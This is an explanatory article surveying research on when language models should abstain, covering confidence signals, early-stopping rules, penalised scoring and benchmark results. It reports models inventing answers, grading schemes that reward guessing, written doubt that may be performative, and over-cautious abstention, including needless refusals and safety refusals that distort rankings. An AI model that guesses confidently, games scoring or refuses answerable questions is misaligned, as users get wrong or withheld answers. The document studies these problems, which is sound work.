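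The computing objection is a weak reason for models to keep guessing, because it applies mainly to methods that generate several answers and measure how much they disagree. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) puts the usual number at 5 to 20 answers per question, which would multiply the computing a chatbot needs. It proposes a method that needs no extra answers because it does most of the computation during training. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) makes small changes to the model's input vectors and measures the effect. On a model with 8 billion parameters, this added between 0.28 and 0.90 seconds to an answer that took 12.79 seconds, or about 2% to 7%. A model trained to write "I don't know" needs no separate estimate.

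### Guesses with a label

Yona and colleagues propose that a model answer and express whatever doubt it has, instead of guessing as models do now. If a model has 100 answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, abstaining on all of them withholds about 60 right answers to avoid about 40 errors. Marking them all as uncertain would keep the right answers and still warn the reader about the errors.

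When a fact is missing, the label can state what the model assumed, but models seldom do this unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in one that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions, answered 31.8% correctly and answered 34.5% wrongly. Some of the incomplete questions still contained strong clues, which probably raised the share of correct answers.

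Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the gap, though the instruction to be concise may have discouraged such remarks. The models' hedging was also an unreliable sign of error. Across both forms of the questions, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones, but three-quarters of all wrong answers carried no hedge. A labelled guess is a good alternative to stopping, but a model that simply keeps answering usually doesn't label its guesses.

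### Creative work and expert intuition

A confidence threshold makes little sense for the opening line of a story, because no fact makes one line correct. Yona and colleagues exclude creative work from their proposal for this reason. In Fortune (2023), the president of Jasper AI, which sells a tool for writing marketing copy, called hallucinations "an added bonus" because they gave customers new ideas. But marketing copy can also contain prices or statistics, and a model can invent a slogan freely while marking a statistic as unverified.

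Training or software that reduces errors might make a model less inventive. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It measured how many of the techniques a model used on coding problems were absent from human solutions, and how varied the wording of its stories was.

In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them and revises the draft. This raised originality in most models, by up to about 12.5% on the coding problems, so stopping to question a draft can evidently help a model find new ideas. DoLa, which adjusts the model's predictions by subtracting those of an earlier layer, mostly lowered originality slightly. Looking up documents made little difference. None of these methods involved training a model to abstain, however,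 and that could still reduce originality.

Expert judgement is a harder case because experts often can't explain how they know something. *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this kind of intuition to one of the networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The network proposes strong moves but gives no reasons for them, and AlphaGo would have too many continuations to search without these proposals. A model that stopped whenever it couldn't justify a judgement would lose good intuitive judgements.

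The essay nevertheless concludes that early advanced AI systems should not rely on intuition, which people would have to take on faith, and favors systems whose reasoning people can check. AlphaGo itself doesn't rely on intuition alone, since it also searches ahead to test proposed moves.

The argument from intuition is also a weaker objection to requiring a level of confidence than to requiring reasons. If a doctor's hunches about a certain illness prove right 90% of the time, they pass an 80% threshold even if the doctor can't explain them. The threshold is harder to apply in unfamiliar cases, where nobody knows how often the hunches are right.

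### Whether more capable models still need to stop

A more capable model can answer more questions correctly, so it should need to stop less often. *These models are smart as heck but they are not wise* (2026), an August blog post, accepts this but complains that current models "will try 100 things" to get past an obstacle. It favors having a small model check in often and a large one less often, because the large one can find more information itself. But it says the large model should still stop in some cases where it could have made an educated guess.

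Capability helps with a missing premise only if the model can get access to the fact. An able agent might find the dog's weight in a vet's records. If no record exists, the agent can at best estimate how likely each weight is, and the range of doses stays wide. Claude Opus 4.6 solved most of the *HiL-Bench* database tasks when it had all the information, but not when it had to ask for some of it, so technical ability was not the main obstacle there either.

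A model with search tools also needs to recognise its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues point out that it still has to decide when to search and whether to rely on what it finds.

Strong systems can also solve the wrong problem. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports on an earlier version of Aletheia. Of its 200 solutions to open problems that mathematicians could judge right or wrong, 63 were correct under some reading of the problem, but only 13 were correct under the intended one. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes one of the four systems in the later First Proof test, also names misinterpretation as a significant cause of failure, although GPT-5.5-Pro had screened each problem to check that it was self-contained and accurately stated. A proof checker would not catch such a mistake, because it tests whether a proof establishes the statement it receives, not whether the mathematician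 meant that statement.

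## Whether a model can tell when to stop

Any design for stopping partway needs a sign that the answer is going wrong. Singh assumes that the doubt is already present inside the model and only needs a way to interrupt the answer. For that to work, the sign must exist, it must work on kinds of questions that weren't used to find it, and the model must act on it. Researchers have good evidence that such signs exist but less evidence that they carry over to new tasks, and models act on them only some of the time.

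### A default refusal

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes one such sign in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers traced features, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to something recognisable, such as a famous name. In this model, the features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default. When a question mentions something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the model answers. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model didn't recognise the name and declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

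The same thing can happen without interference if the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and the model then had to produce a title.

The circuit therefore responds to whether the subject is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has the answer. The model would probably still answer the question about the dog's dose, since dogs and prednisone are both familiar and only the weight is missing. The researchers traced a few prompts in one model, so their work doesn't show what share of invented answers comes from such misfires.

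### How confidence affects abstention

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether models use their confidence when they decide to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, ran an experiment in four phases:

1. The models answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded each model's confidence in its choice.
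2. The models saw the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.
3. The researchers raised or lowered the confidence signal inside one model and counted how often it abstained.
4. The researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Their conclusions therefore apply to models that already abstain fairly often.

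They measured confidence mainly as the probability a model gave its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would abstain in the second much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

But GPT-4o was not very good at choosing which questions to abstain on. Without the option to abstain, it got 63.7% of questions right. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6%, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have left about 27.6% right and 15.8% wrong. The prompt may have made the model too cautious by falsely warning that some questions might have no correct option.

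In the third phase, the researchers averaged Gemma's internal activity over 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, and subtracted the average for 25 where it only barely favoured an answer. They then added multiples of this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted them from it, while it responded to 500 other questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of these questions. It abstained on 66.5% with the largest subtraction and 7.0% with the largest addition.

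This is strong evidence that an internal signal controls abstention. It is less clear whether that signal is confidence in the answer, because the researchers chose the two groups of questions partly by how much the model favoured abstaining. Accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% at the lowest setting to 53.7% at the highest, which implies that the model was right on about half of the extra questions it answered. At the lowest setting, it had therefore been withholding many correct answers.

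In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. Even with the threshold at only 46%, it abstained half the time when it was 80% confident. Gemma hardly responded to the same instructions, so the researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. This fits Moon's finding that a prompt's wording can matter more than the threshold it states.

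Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma's internal activity contained information about its errors that its output didn't show. They trained a simple classifier to use the activity just before each answer to predict whether the answer would be right. The classifier's AUROC was 0.59, only a little above the 0.5 expected by chance. The output probabilities did about as well, at 0.62. On these questions, the model seems to have had little hidden information about its mistakes that it could have acted on.

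All the questions had answers, and the models replied with a single option and no reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model can detect a missing premise or a mistake halfway through a solution.

### What stated confidence measures

The models in these experiments also rated their confidence in words such as "likely". These ratings were worse than the output probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but adding them improved predictions of when a model would abstain. Kumaran (2026) investigated why in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model answered a question and rated its confidence before being told that it would have any further choice. It was then shown its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

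In four models without reasoning traces, the ratings in words separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the output probabilities. The ratings were better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was right, typically by 0.13. After Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that the output probabilities could explain, the rest was almost unrelated to correctness but still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer. In four reasoning models, the ratings also predicted this better than they predicted correctness.

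When a model writes "I'm 90% sure", the number may mostly reflect how ready it is to commit to an answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports compatible evidence that the signals for calibration and stated confidence lie in orthogonal directions inside the network, so one can change while the other stays the same. A model with a usable internal estimate won't necessarily report it, which is a good reason to train stated confidence directly, as Damani and colleagues did.

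### Interrupting a model mid-reasoning

The evidence of an internal signal is stronger for questions with no answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models 1,000 math problems that lacked essential information. One problem was to evaluate (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 − 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3), with no definition of ⊗. The researchers prompted the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable.

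The models failed in two ways. Some invented the missing fact and gave an answer. Others identified the gap but kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit. On a smaller test set of 284 unanswerable problems, the weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstained on 16.9%, invented answers to 27.8% and never finished the other 55.3%.

The researchers then went back to the failures, cut off the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the unfinished cases, the model could correctly abstain. It could also do so in a smaller but notable share of the cases with invented answers, and that share rose with model size. When asked why a problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason.

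These explanations are weaker evidence than they look, because the request reveals that the problem has no answer. Interrupting a model many times also gives it many chances to say "I don't know". A classifier trained on the models' internal activity provides stronger evidence. It separated answerable from unanswerable problems with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.94, and did about as well on a set of simpler word problems that were not in its training data. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, which suggests that the models gradually gathered evidence that a problem was unanswerable.

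The models that failed also produced "I don't know" at fewer of the stopping points, and assigned it a lower probability when they did. The doubt seems to be present but too weak to end the reasoning. This may explain Qiu and colleagues' finding that models write so much after their first sign of doubt.

Liu and colleagues used the classifier to build an intervention that does not require retraining the model. At the end of each segment of reasoning, the classifier estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable. If this exceeds 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the problem set, a program inserts a note that information may be missing, with instructions not to guess and to reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on a missing value. The program can also end the reasoning early. The table gives results, in per cent, for the smaller test set and an equal number of answerable problems.

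| Model | Unanswerable: abstained alone | Unanswerable: abstained with intervention | Answerable: right alone | Answerable: right with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

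The models also gave the correct reason for abstaining on 53–69% of the unanswerable problems, up from 14–48%. A user could then supply the missing fact.

Ending the reasoning early without the instruction made Qwen3-8B abstain more often than it did alone, but it also raised the share of problems for which the model invented an answer from 16.6% to 30.3%. A pause mid-answer doesn't by itself make a model admit ignorance, because the model also needs to treat "I don't know" as an acceptable way to finish.

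### Counting expressions of doubt

A program can also look for signs of trouble in the reasoning trace, without access to the model's internal activity. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, collected 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that are more common in traces for unanswerable problems. They designed two rules that stop a model when these phrases become unusually frequent.

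The first rule, called renewal stopping, compares the number of phrases with the number expected for an answerable question. Let μ be the average gap between phrases in traces for answerable questions, in tokens, and σ the standard deviation of those gaps. After t tokens, a trace should contain about t/μ phrases. If it contains N, the test statistic is

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

Suppose μ and σ are both 200. After 1,000 tokens, the expected count is 5 phrases. If the program finds 12, Z is 7/√5, or about 3.1. The program checks every 250 tokens, and each check adds another chance of a false stop, so the cutoff has to be stricter than for a single test. With eight checks and a 5% overall risk of a false stop, the cutoff is about 2.5, so the program stops the model. The calculation treats the gaps and the checks as independent, which they aren't, so the 5% is approximate.

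The other rule, maxwise conformal stopping, has a proven limit on false stops. At each check, the program divides the number of phrases by the length of the trace. It does this for a set of answerable questions and records the highest value in each trace. With 199 such traces and a 5% limit, the cutoff is the 190th value in ascending order. The highest value for a new answerable question of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 200th among them. It can exceed the cutoff only if it is one of the 10 highest, so the chance of a false stop is at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

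The proof holds only if the new questions come from the same population as the old ones, and it doesn't establish how many unanswerable questions the rule will catch. Xie and colleagues set their cutoffs using grade-school problems, then tested 12 reasoning models on four collections, three of them from other sources. Renewal stopping halted the models on 47% to 71% of unanswerable questions and 0.8% to 3.8% of answerable ones. The other rule halted them on 49% to 75% of unanswerable questions and 2.6% to 5.5% of answerable ones. Telling the models to answer only if they were confident led them to abstain on at most 12% of unanswerable questions.

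Even a low rate of false stops can produce many false stops if most questions are answerable. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 questions lack a fact needed to answer them. A rule that catches 69.75% of these and wrongly stops on 3.75% of the rest, as renewal stopping did on the grade-school problems, would make about 35 correct stops and 36 false ones. This might be tolerable if the program asked the user a short question at each stop. If it refused to answer instead, about half of the refusals would be mistakes.

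### Predicting failure on hard problems

A model can also fail on a problem that has an answer. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures for four open reasoning models, mostly on competition mathematics.

One method compares how often confident phrases, such as "no mistake", and uncertain ones, such as "not entirely sure", appear in the reasoning trace. It divides the trace into stages and flags the problem if uncertain phrases are more frequent than confident ones in a large enough share of the stages so far. This method was about 86% accurate at distinguishing problems the model would solve from those it wouldn't. The other method uses the model's internal state at the last token of the question, before reasoning begins. A simple classifier trained on these states was 97% to 99% accurate on a mixture of mathematics problems.

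The method that used the internal state flagged 97% to 99% of the problems that the models would have got wrong, and at most 4% of those they would have got right. When either method predicted failure, a program had the model say that the question was beyond its ability and outline a possible approach in a few steps. This partial answer may be more useful to the mathematics student than thousands of tokens of failed attempts.

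Failure is probably harder to predict than these figures suggest. When the researchers trained and tested the classifier only on GSM8K, its accuracy fell to between 70% and 89%, so some of its success on the mixture came from telling hard kinds of problem from easy ones. At least 97% of the failed attempts were also still unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and failure is easy to detect when a model repeats itself for that long. The test contained few short, fluent wrong answers, which are the most likely to mislead a user.

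### Signals on unfamiliar tasks

Even a real signal can be unreliable on new kinds of question. Xie and colleagues tested the internal classifier designed by Liu and colleagues. They chose its cutoff using grade-school problems, so that it would rarely stop an answerable one. The table compares the classifier with renewal stopping on problems from the same source as those grade-school problems and on mathematics questions from MMLU. Each cell gives the percentage of answerable questions stopped by mistake, then the percentage of unanswerable questions caught.

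| Model | Questions | Internal classifier | Renewal stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | Same source | 3.0 / 64.0 | 5.0 / 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-14B | MMLU | 30.8 / 97.7 | 0.8 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Same source | 6.0 / 88.0 | 4.0 / 88.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | MMLU | 40.6 / 95.5 | 1.5 / 82.7 |

On MMLU, the classifier stopped the models on nearly a third or more of the answerable questions. It still stopped them on more of the unanswerable ones, so the signal remained, but the old cutoff was now much too low. Xie and colleagues suspect that internal activity mixes several kinds of information, and that the classifier picked up some unrelated to missing facts. Phrases such as "impossible to determine" keep their meaning across subjects.

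Zhang and colleagues report better transfer. They trained classifiers on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, which flagged 90.5% to 100% of the GSM8K and AIME problems that the models failed. However, they don't report how many solvable problems these classifiers flagged, and a classifier that flagged everything would also score 100%. On programming problems, classifiers trained on internal states were 77% to 94% accurate, less than on the mixed mathematics. They suggest that a programming problem's difficulty is less obvious from its text, and that a model may have to start work before the signal appears. If so, a system that decides only at the start will miss some failures.

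### Confidence that rises too early

Some systems stop a model's reasoning when it seems confident in its answer. This works badly if the model becomes confident before it has done the reasoning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured when the answers of two 32-billion-parameter models became fixed. They cut each reasoning trace at 11 evenly spaced points, from start to finish, and asked for an answer several times at each. They took the share of these answers that matched the final one as the model's confidence. If the share climbed steadily from 10% to 100%, the reasoning probably helped to determine the answer, but if it was 95% throughout, the answer was fixed before the model wrote any reasoning.

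Another language model, o3-mini, then checked the traces for logical flaws. On a set of commonsense questions, traces with early confidence had 2.8 times as many flaws as those where confidence rose gradually. On three harder sets, the ratio was only 1.1 to 1.3. The difference on the commonsense questions remained when the researchers looked only at correct answers, so wrong answers alone did not explain it.

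The checker may also have made mistakes. In one trace that the researchers present as flawed, the question is which idea a man named James would not like. James would probably favour one option, according to the quoted reasoning, and the model's answer is a different one. This seems consistent, although the researchers count it as a contradiction.

Early confidence can also be justified, since a question like 7 × 8 doesn't need a long chain of reasoning. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* that correct traces often reach high confidence early, while incorrect ones tend to be long and unproductive. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina found in *Confidence Leaps in LLM Reasoning* that confidence often jumps suddenly, and they use the jump as a signal to stop and answer. When confidence is high near the start of a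 trace, the timing alone therefore doesn't show whether the question was easy or the model skipped the work.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) compares several confidence measures for detecting reasoning that relies on shortcuts. None worked well in every setting, and the models' own reports of confidence were highly unreliable. More reasoning may not help either. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that if a model commits to a hypothesis at the start, what it writes afterwards will tend to support it. The model's stated confidence then rises as the reasoning gets longer, while its chance of being right stays the same. The argument assumes that the model never abandons its first hypothesis, but real models sometimes do.

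Training can reduce premature confidence. Gai and colleagues rewarded small models for becoming confident gradually and penalised them for committing to an answer early. Accuracy on hard arithmetic puzzles was 42 percentage points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning. They also found that premature confidence is more common in larger models and on harder problems, so scale alone may not remove it.

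### Whether written doubt reflects the computation

If a model has already settled on an answer, a later "Wait, let me check" may be only a habit of style. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* tests for this by comparing what a classifier can read about the final answer from the model's internal activity, what the model answers when cut off, and what another language model can infer from the text so far. If the internal activity or the forced answer reveals the final answer long before the text does, the text is partly a performance. The same comparison can show whether words such as "Wait" coincide with a drop in the model's internal confidence.

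In an extreme case that Gai and colleagues found during training, one small model had stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only the final equation for each arithmetic puzzle. When they told it to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles and its explanations contained 169 flaws. A model that had kept writing out its reasoning solved 98, with 2 flaws.

A stopping rule can work by counting phrases of doubt, sincere or not, as long as they are more common when something is wrong. But if the link between the phrases and errors rests on a habit of wording, it could easily break. If a developer trained a model to sound more decisive in its trace, the phrases might become rarer while the errors stayed. The method also needs the full trace, which many commercial models hide or summarise.

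Some errors may give no warning in either the text or the model's internal activity. If a false date appears often enough in the training data, a model could recall it just as it recalls a true one. Zhang and colleagues found that when a trace expressed more confidence than doubt, the answer was still wrong in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. A better pause mechanism would not catch an error that produces no sign of doubt. That requires evidence from outside the model, such as a search or a calculation by another program.

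## How to score a model that stops

If a test gives "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer, developers gain little from a model that stops when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models score answers this way, and that models will keep guessing until the scoring changes.

### Grading that rewards guesses

A test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else favours guessing, as does the basic reward in reinforcement learning. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

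Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests used in popular public rankings of models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply containing factual errors can get 5 or 6, so a made-up answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same flaw in four other widely used tests, including GSM8K. It notes that test scores affect which models developers release, but affect training only where developers also train on the test's questions. Changing public tests would therefore leave much of training unchanged, and Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much leaderboards influence developers' choices. User feedback also discourages caveats, as OpenAI's changes to GPT-5.3 Instant showed. Better scoring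 would remove one reason to build models that guess, but others would probably remain.

### Two models and a hundred questions

Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right. Model B abstains on 40 and gets 54 of the other 60 right. If each error subtracts λ points, A scores 70 − 30λ and B scores 54 − 6λ.

| Penalty for an error (λ) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 54 |
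| 1 | 40 | 48 |
| 3 | −20 | 36 |

A scores higher than B when λ is below 2/3 and lower when it is above. Compared with B, A has 16 more right answers and 24 more errors, so its additional 40 answers are in effect right 40% of the time. A penalty of 2/3 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 40%. Which model is better depends on how much an error harms the user, which the test questions don't measure.

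*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point and an error subtracts more than about a twelfth of a point, GPT-5-mini ranks higher. SimpleQA already records abstentions separately, and its creators didn't intend accuracy to be the headline figure, but people often use it that way.

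### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. A prompt might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because an error loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. (Their 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) They would add such rules to established tests, including the programming test SWE-bench, because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards. Nobody has to agree on how bad an error is, since any penalty is fair if the question states it. Some school exams have worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

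The *Nature* article tests whether this would change what developers choose to build. The researchers applied a simple method for reducing errors to four leading models of the time on SimpleQA. With this method, a model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. Each cell gives the average score per question without the method, then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
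|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

Under ordinary grading, shown in the first column of scores, the method lowers every model's score, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, it raises every score whether or not the prompt states the rule, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the rule has a smaller effect. It keeps the method from hurting plain accuracy, but only because the procedure changes when the prompt says there is no penalty. The model then picks the better of its two answers and never abstains.

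Stating the scoring rule in the prompt makes models easier to compare. When told that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini guessed as freely as o4-mini and got slightly more questions right (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy under ordinary grading had come from caution.

Real users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a test with a stated rule may reveal little about everyday behaviour. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that answer from a collection of documents, deducts 4 points for an error, which sets the threshold at 80%, without giving the products this rule. This measures the caution customers actually get. But the penalty reflects one view of how serious errors are, and a company whose product is meant for brainstorming could fairly object to it.

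Stating a confidence threshold also lets evaluators test whether the model can follow it. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should not answer the same question at 90%. Moon suggests checking for this, which can be done without knowing the model's confidence. The worst of Moon's small models failed this check on 40% of questions, which scoring at a single threshold would not have revealed.

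Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, warned on a podcast quoted by IBM Think of the opposite extreme, a model that says "I don't know" to everything. That model scores 0 at any penalty, which beats model A at λ = 3. A good score therefore has to appear next to the share of questions the model answered.

### Coverage curves

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers. To draw a coverage curve, a researcher has the model answer every question, ranks the answers by confidence, and calculates the accuracy of the top 20%, the top 40% and so on. Here is an invented curve for model A, with the total score at two penalties.

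| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of the answers given | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1 | 95% | 18 | 16 |
| 40% | 37 | 3 | 93% | 34 | 28 |
| 60% | 53 | 7 | 88% | 46 | 32 |
| 80% | 64 | 16 | 80% | 48 | 16 |
| 100% | 70 | 30 | 70% | 40 | −20 |

Model A could match B's 48 points at λ = 1 by dropping its 20 least confident answers. At 60% coverage, A gets 53 answers right and B gets 54. The two models are almost equally accurate on their most confident answers, so nearly all of the 56-point gap between them at λ = 3 arises because A never abstains. A developer could fix that with a confidence threshold, without further training. If A had got only 42 right at 60% coverage, a threshold would have helped much less.

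No single number shows both how often a model answers and how often its answers are wrong. Accuracy over all questions counts a wrong answer the same as no answer, and accuracy over answered questions doesn't reflect how few the model answered. A penalised score combines the two, but only for one fixed penalty per error. Researchers sometimes report the area under the curve of error rate against coverage (the share of questions answered), but that averages in levels of coverage that nobody would use.

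The curve needs a confidence value for every answer. Commercial models don't always provide one, and the confidence they state in words may be unreliable. The left end of the curve is also unreliable in small tests, since one more error in the first row above would lower accuracy from 95% to 90%.

Moon used a related comparison to judge whether small models abstain on the right questions. If a model abstains on 100 questions, the comparison takes the 100 answers with the lowest confidence scores and counts how many right answers would be lost by abstaining on those instead. When the model estimated after answering whether its answer was right, and that estimate was used as the score, the models' actual choices lost about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions. This disadvantage disappeared with a different self-estimate, which the model gave before answering. The results also depended on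 the grader and on how answers that changed between prompts were treated, so a small difference in this comparison shouldn't decide a ranking.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench*, released by Kirichenko and colleagues in June 2025, mainly tests what models do when a question has no answer, whereas coverage curves usually come from questions that have one. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and ended up with 20, which cover medicine, search queries, moral dilemmas, mathematics and science. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, so they also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, which was generally high.

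Recall ranged from near perfect on one set of questions about things nobody knows to near zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Training for reasoning made models worse, with abstention falling by 24% on average in s1.1 32B and a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B compared with the ordinary models they came from. Giving s1.1 more tokens for its reasoning helped it solve more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat or fell.

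The direction of this result fits the later experiments on reinforcement learning, in which ordinary rewards for right answers made models refuse less. The size is less certain because a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If its mistakes were equally common in both directions, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 15. But if it misclassified one model's replies more often than another's because of their style, it could create a gap where there was none. The researchers checked the classifier on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model.

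A model can grade replies more accurately than a program that looks for set phrases and known answers. In Moon's study, a 30-billion-parameter model matched human-checked labels on 97.1% of a random sample of replies, and the program matched them on 83.8%.

*AbstentionBench* tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its questions remain useful, but its scores don't describe the models people use in late 2026.

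### How current models score

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge in areas including law, health, business and software, uses a penalty of 1, so its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Fable 5.1 came first on plain accuracy, with 68% right. Its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. The site also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of errors among all replies that weren't right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, with the rest unanswered or partly answered. These two models are a real example of A and B. Fable 5.1 would lead if the penalty for an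 error were less than about half a point, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads when the penalty is larger.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. Fable 5.1's would be about 69%, although only 22% of all its answers were wrong. A low rate can also hide a lack of knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but it was not among the top three by net score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

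Models have improved on this kind of test. When the first version appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. The newer version has fewer easy questions, which lowers most scores, so the rise to 54 understates the progress. Familiarity with published questions doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because 86 models scored almost the same on public and private questions.

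Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more right and more wrong answers, with a slightly lower net score. A table showing only accuracy would have made this look like an improvement. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic report, the company treats the net score as its key measure of factual hallucination.

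Developers' own figures need careful reading. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a disclaimer that OpenAI's scores are the best at any level of effort. It also quotes two Stanford researchers who say that the system card, the technical report published with the model, doesn't always explain how OpenAI ran the tests. If a developer took its best accuracy from one level of effort and its lowest error rate from another, no user could get both at once.

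Safety refusals can also distort a ranking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI in which Claude Opus 4.8 retried questions that Claude Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two models together scored 93.18% and ranked second. When Vals counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 detects gaps in its knowledge, so a test of abstention has to count safety refusals separately.

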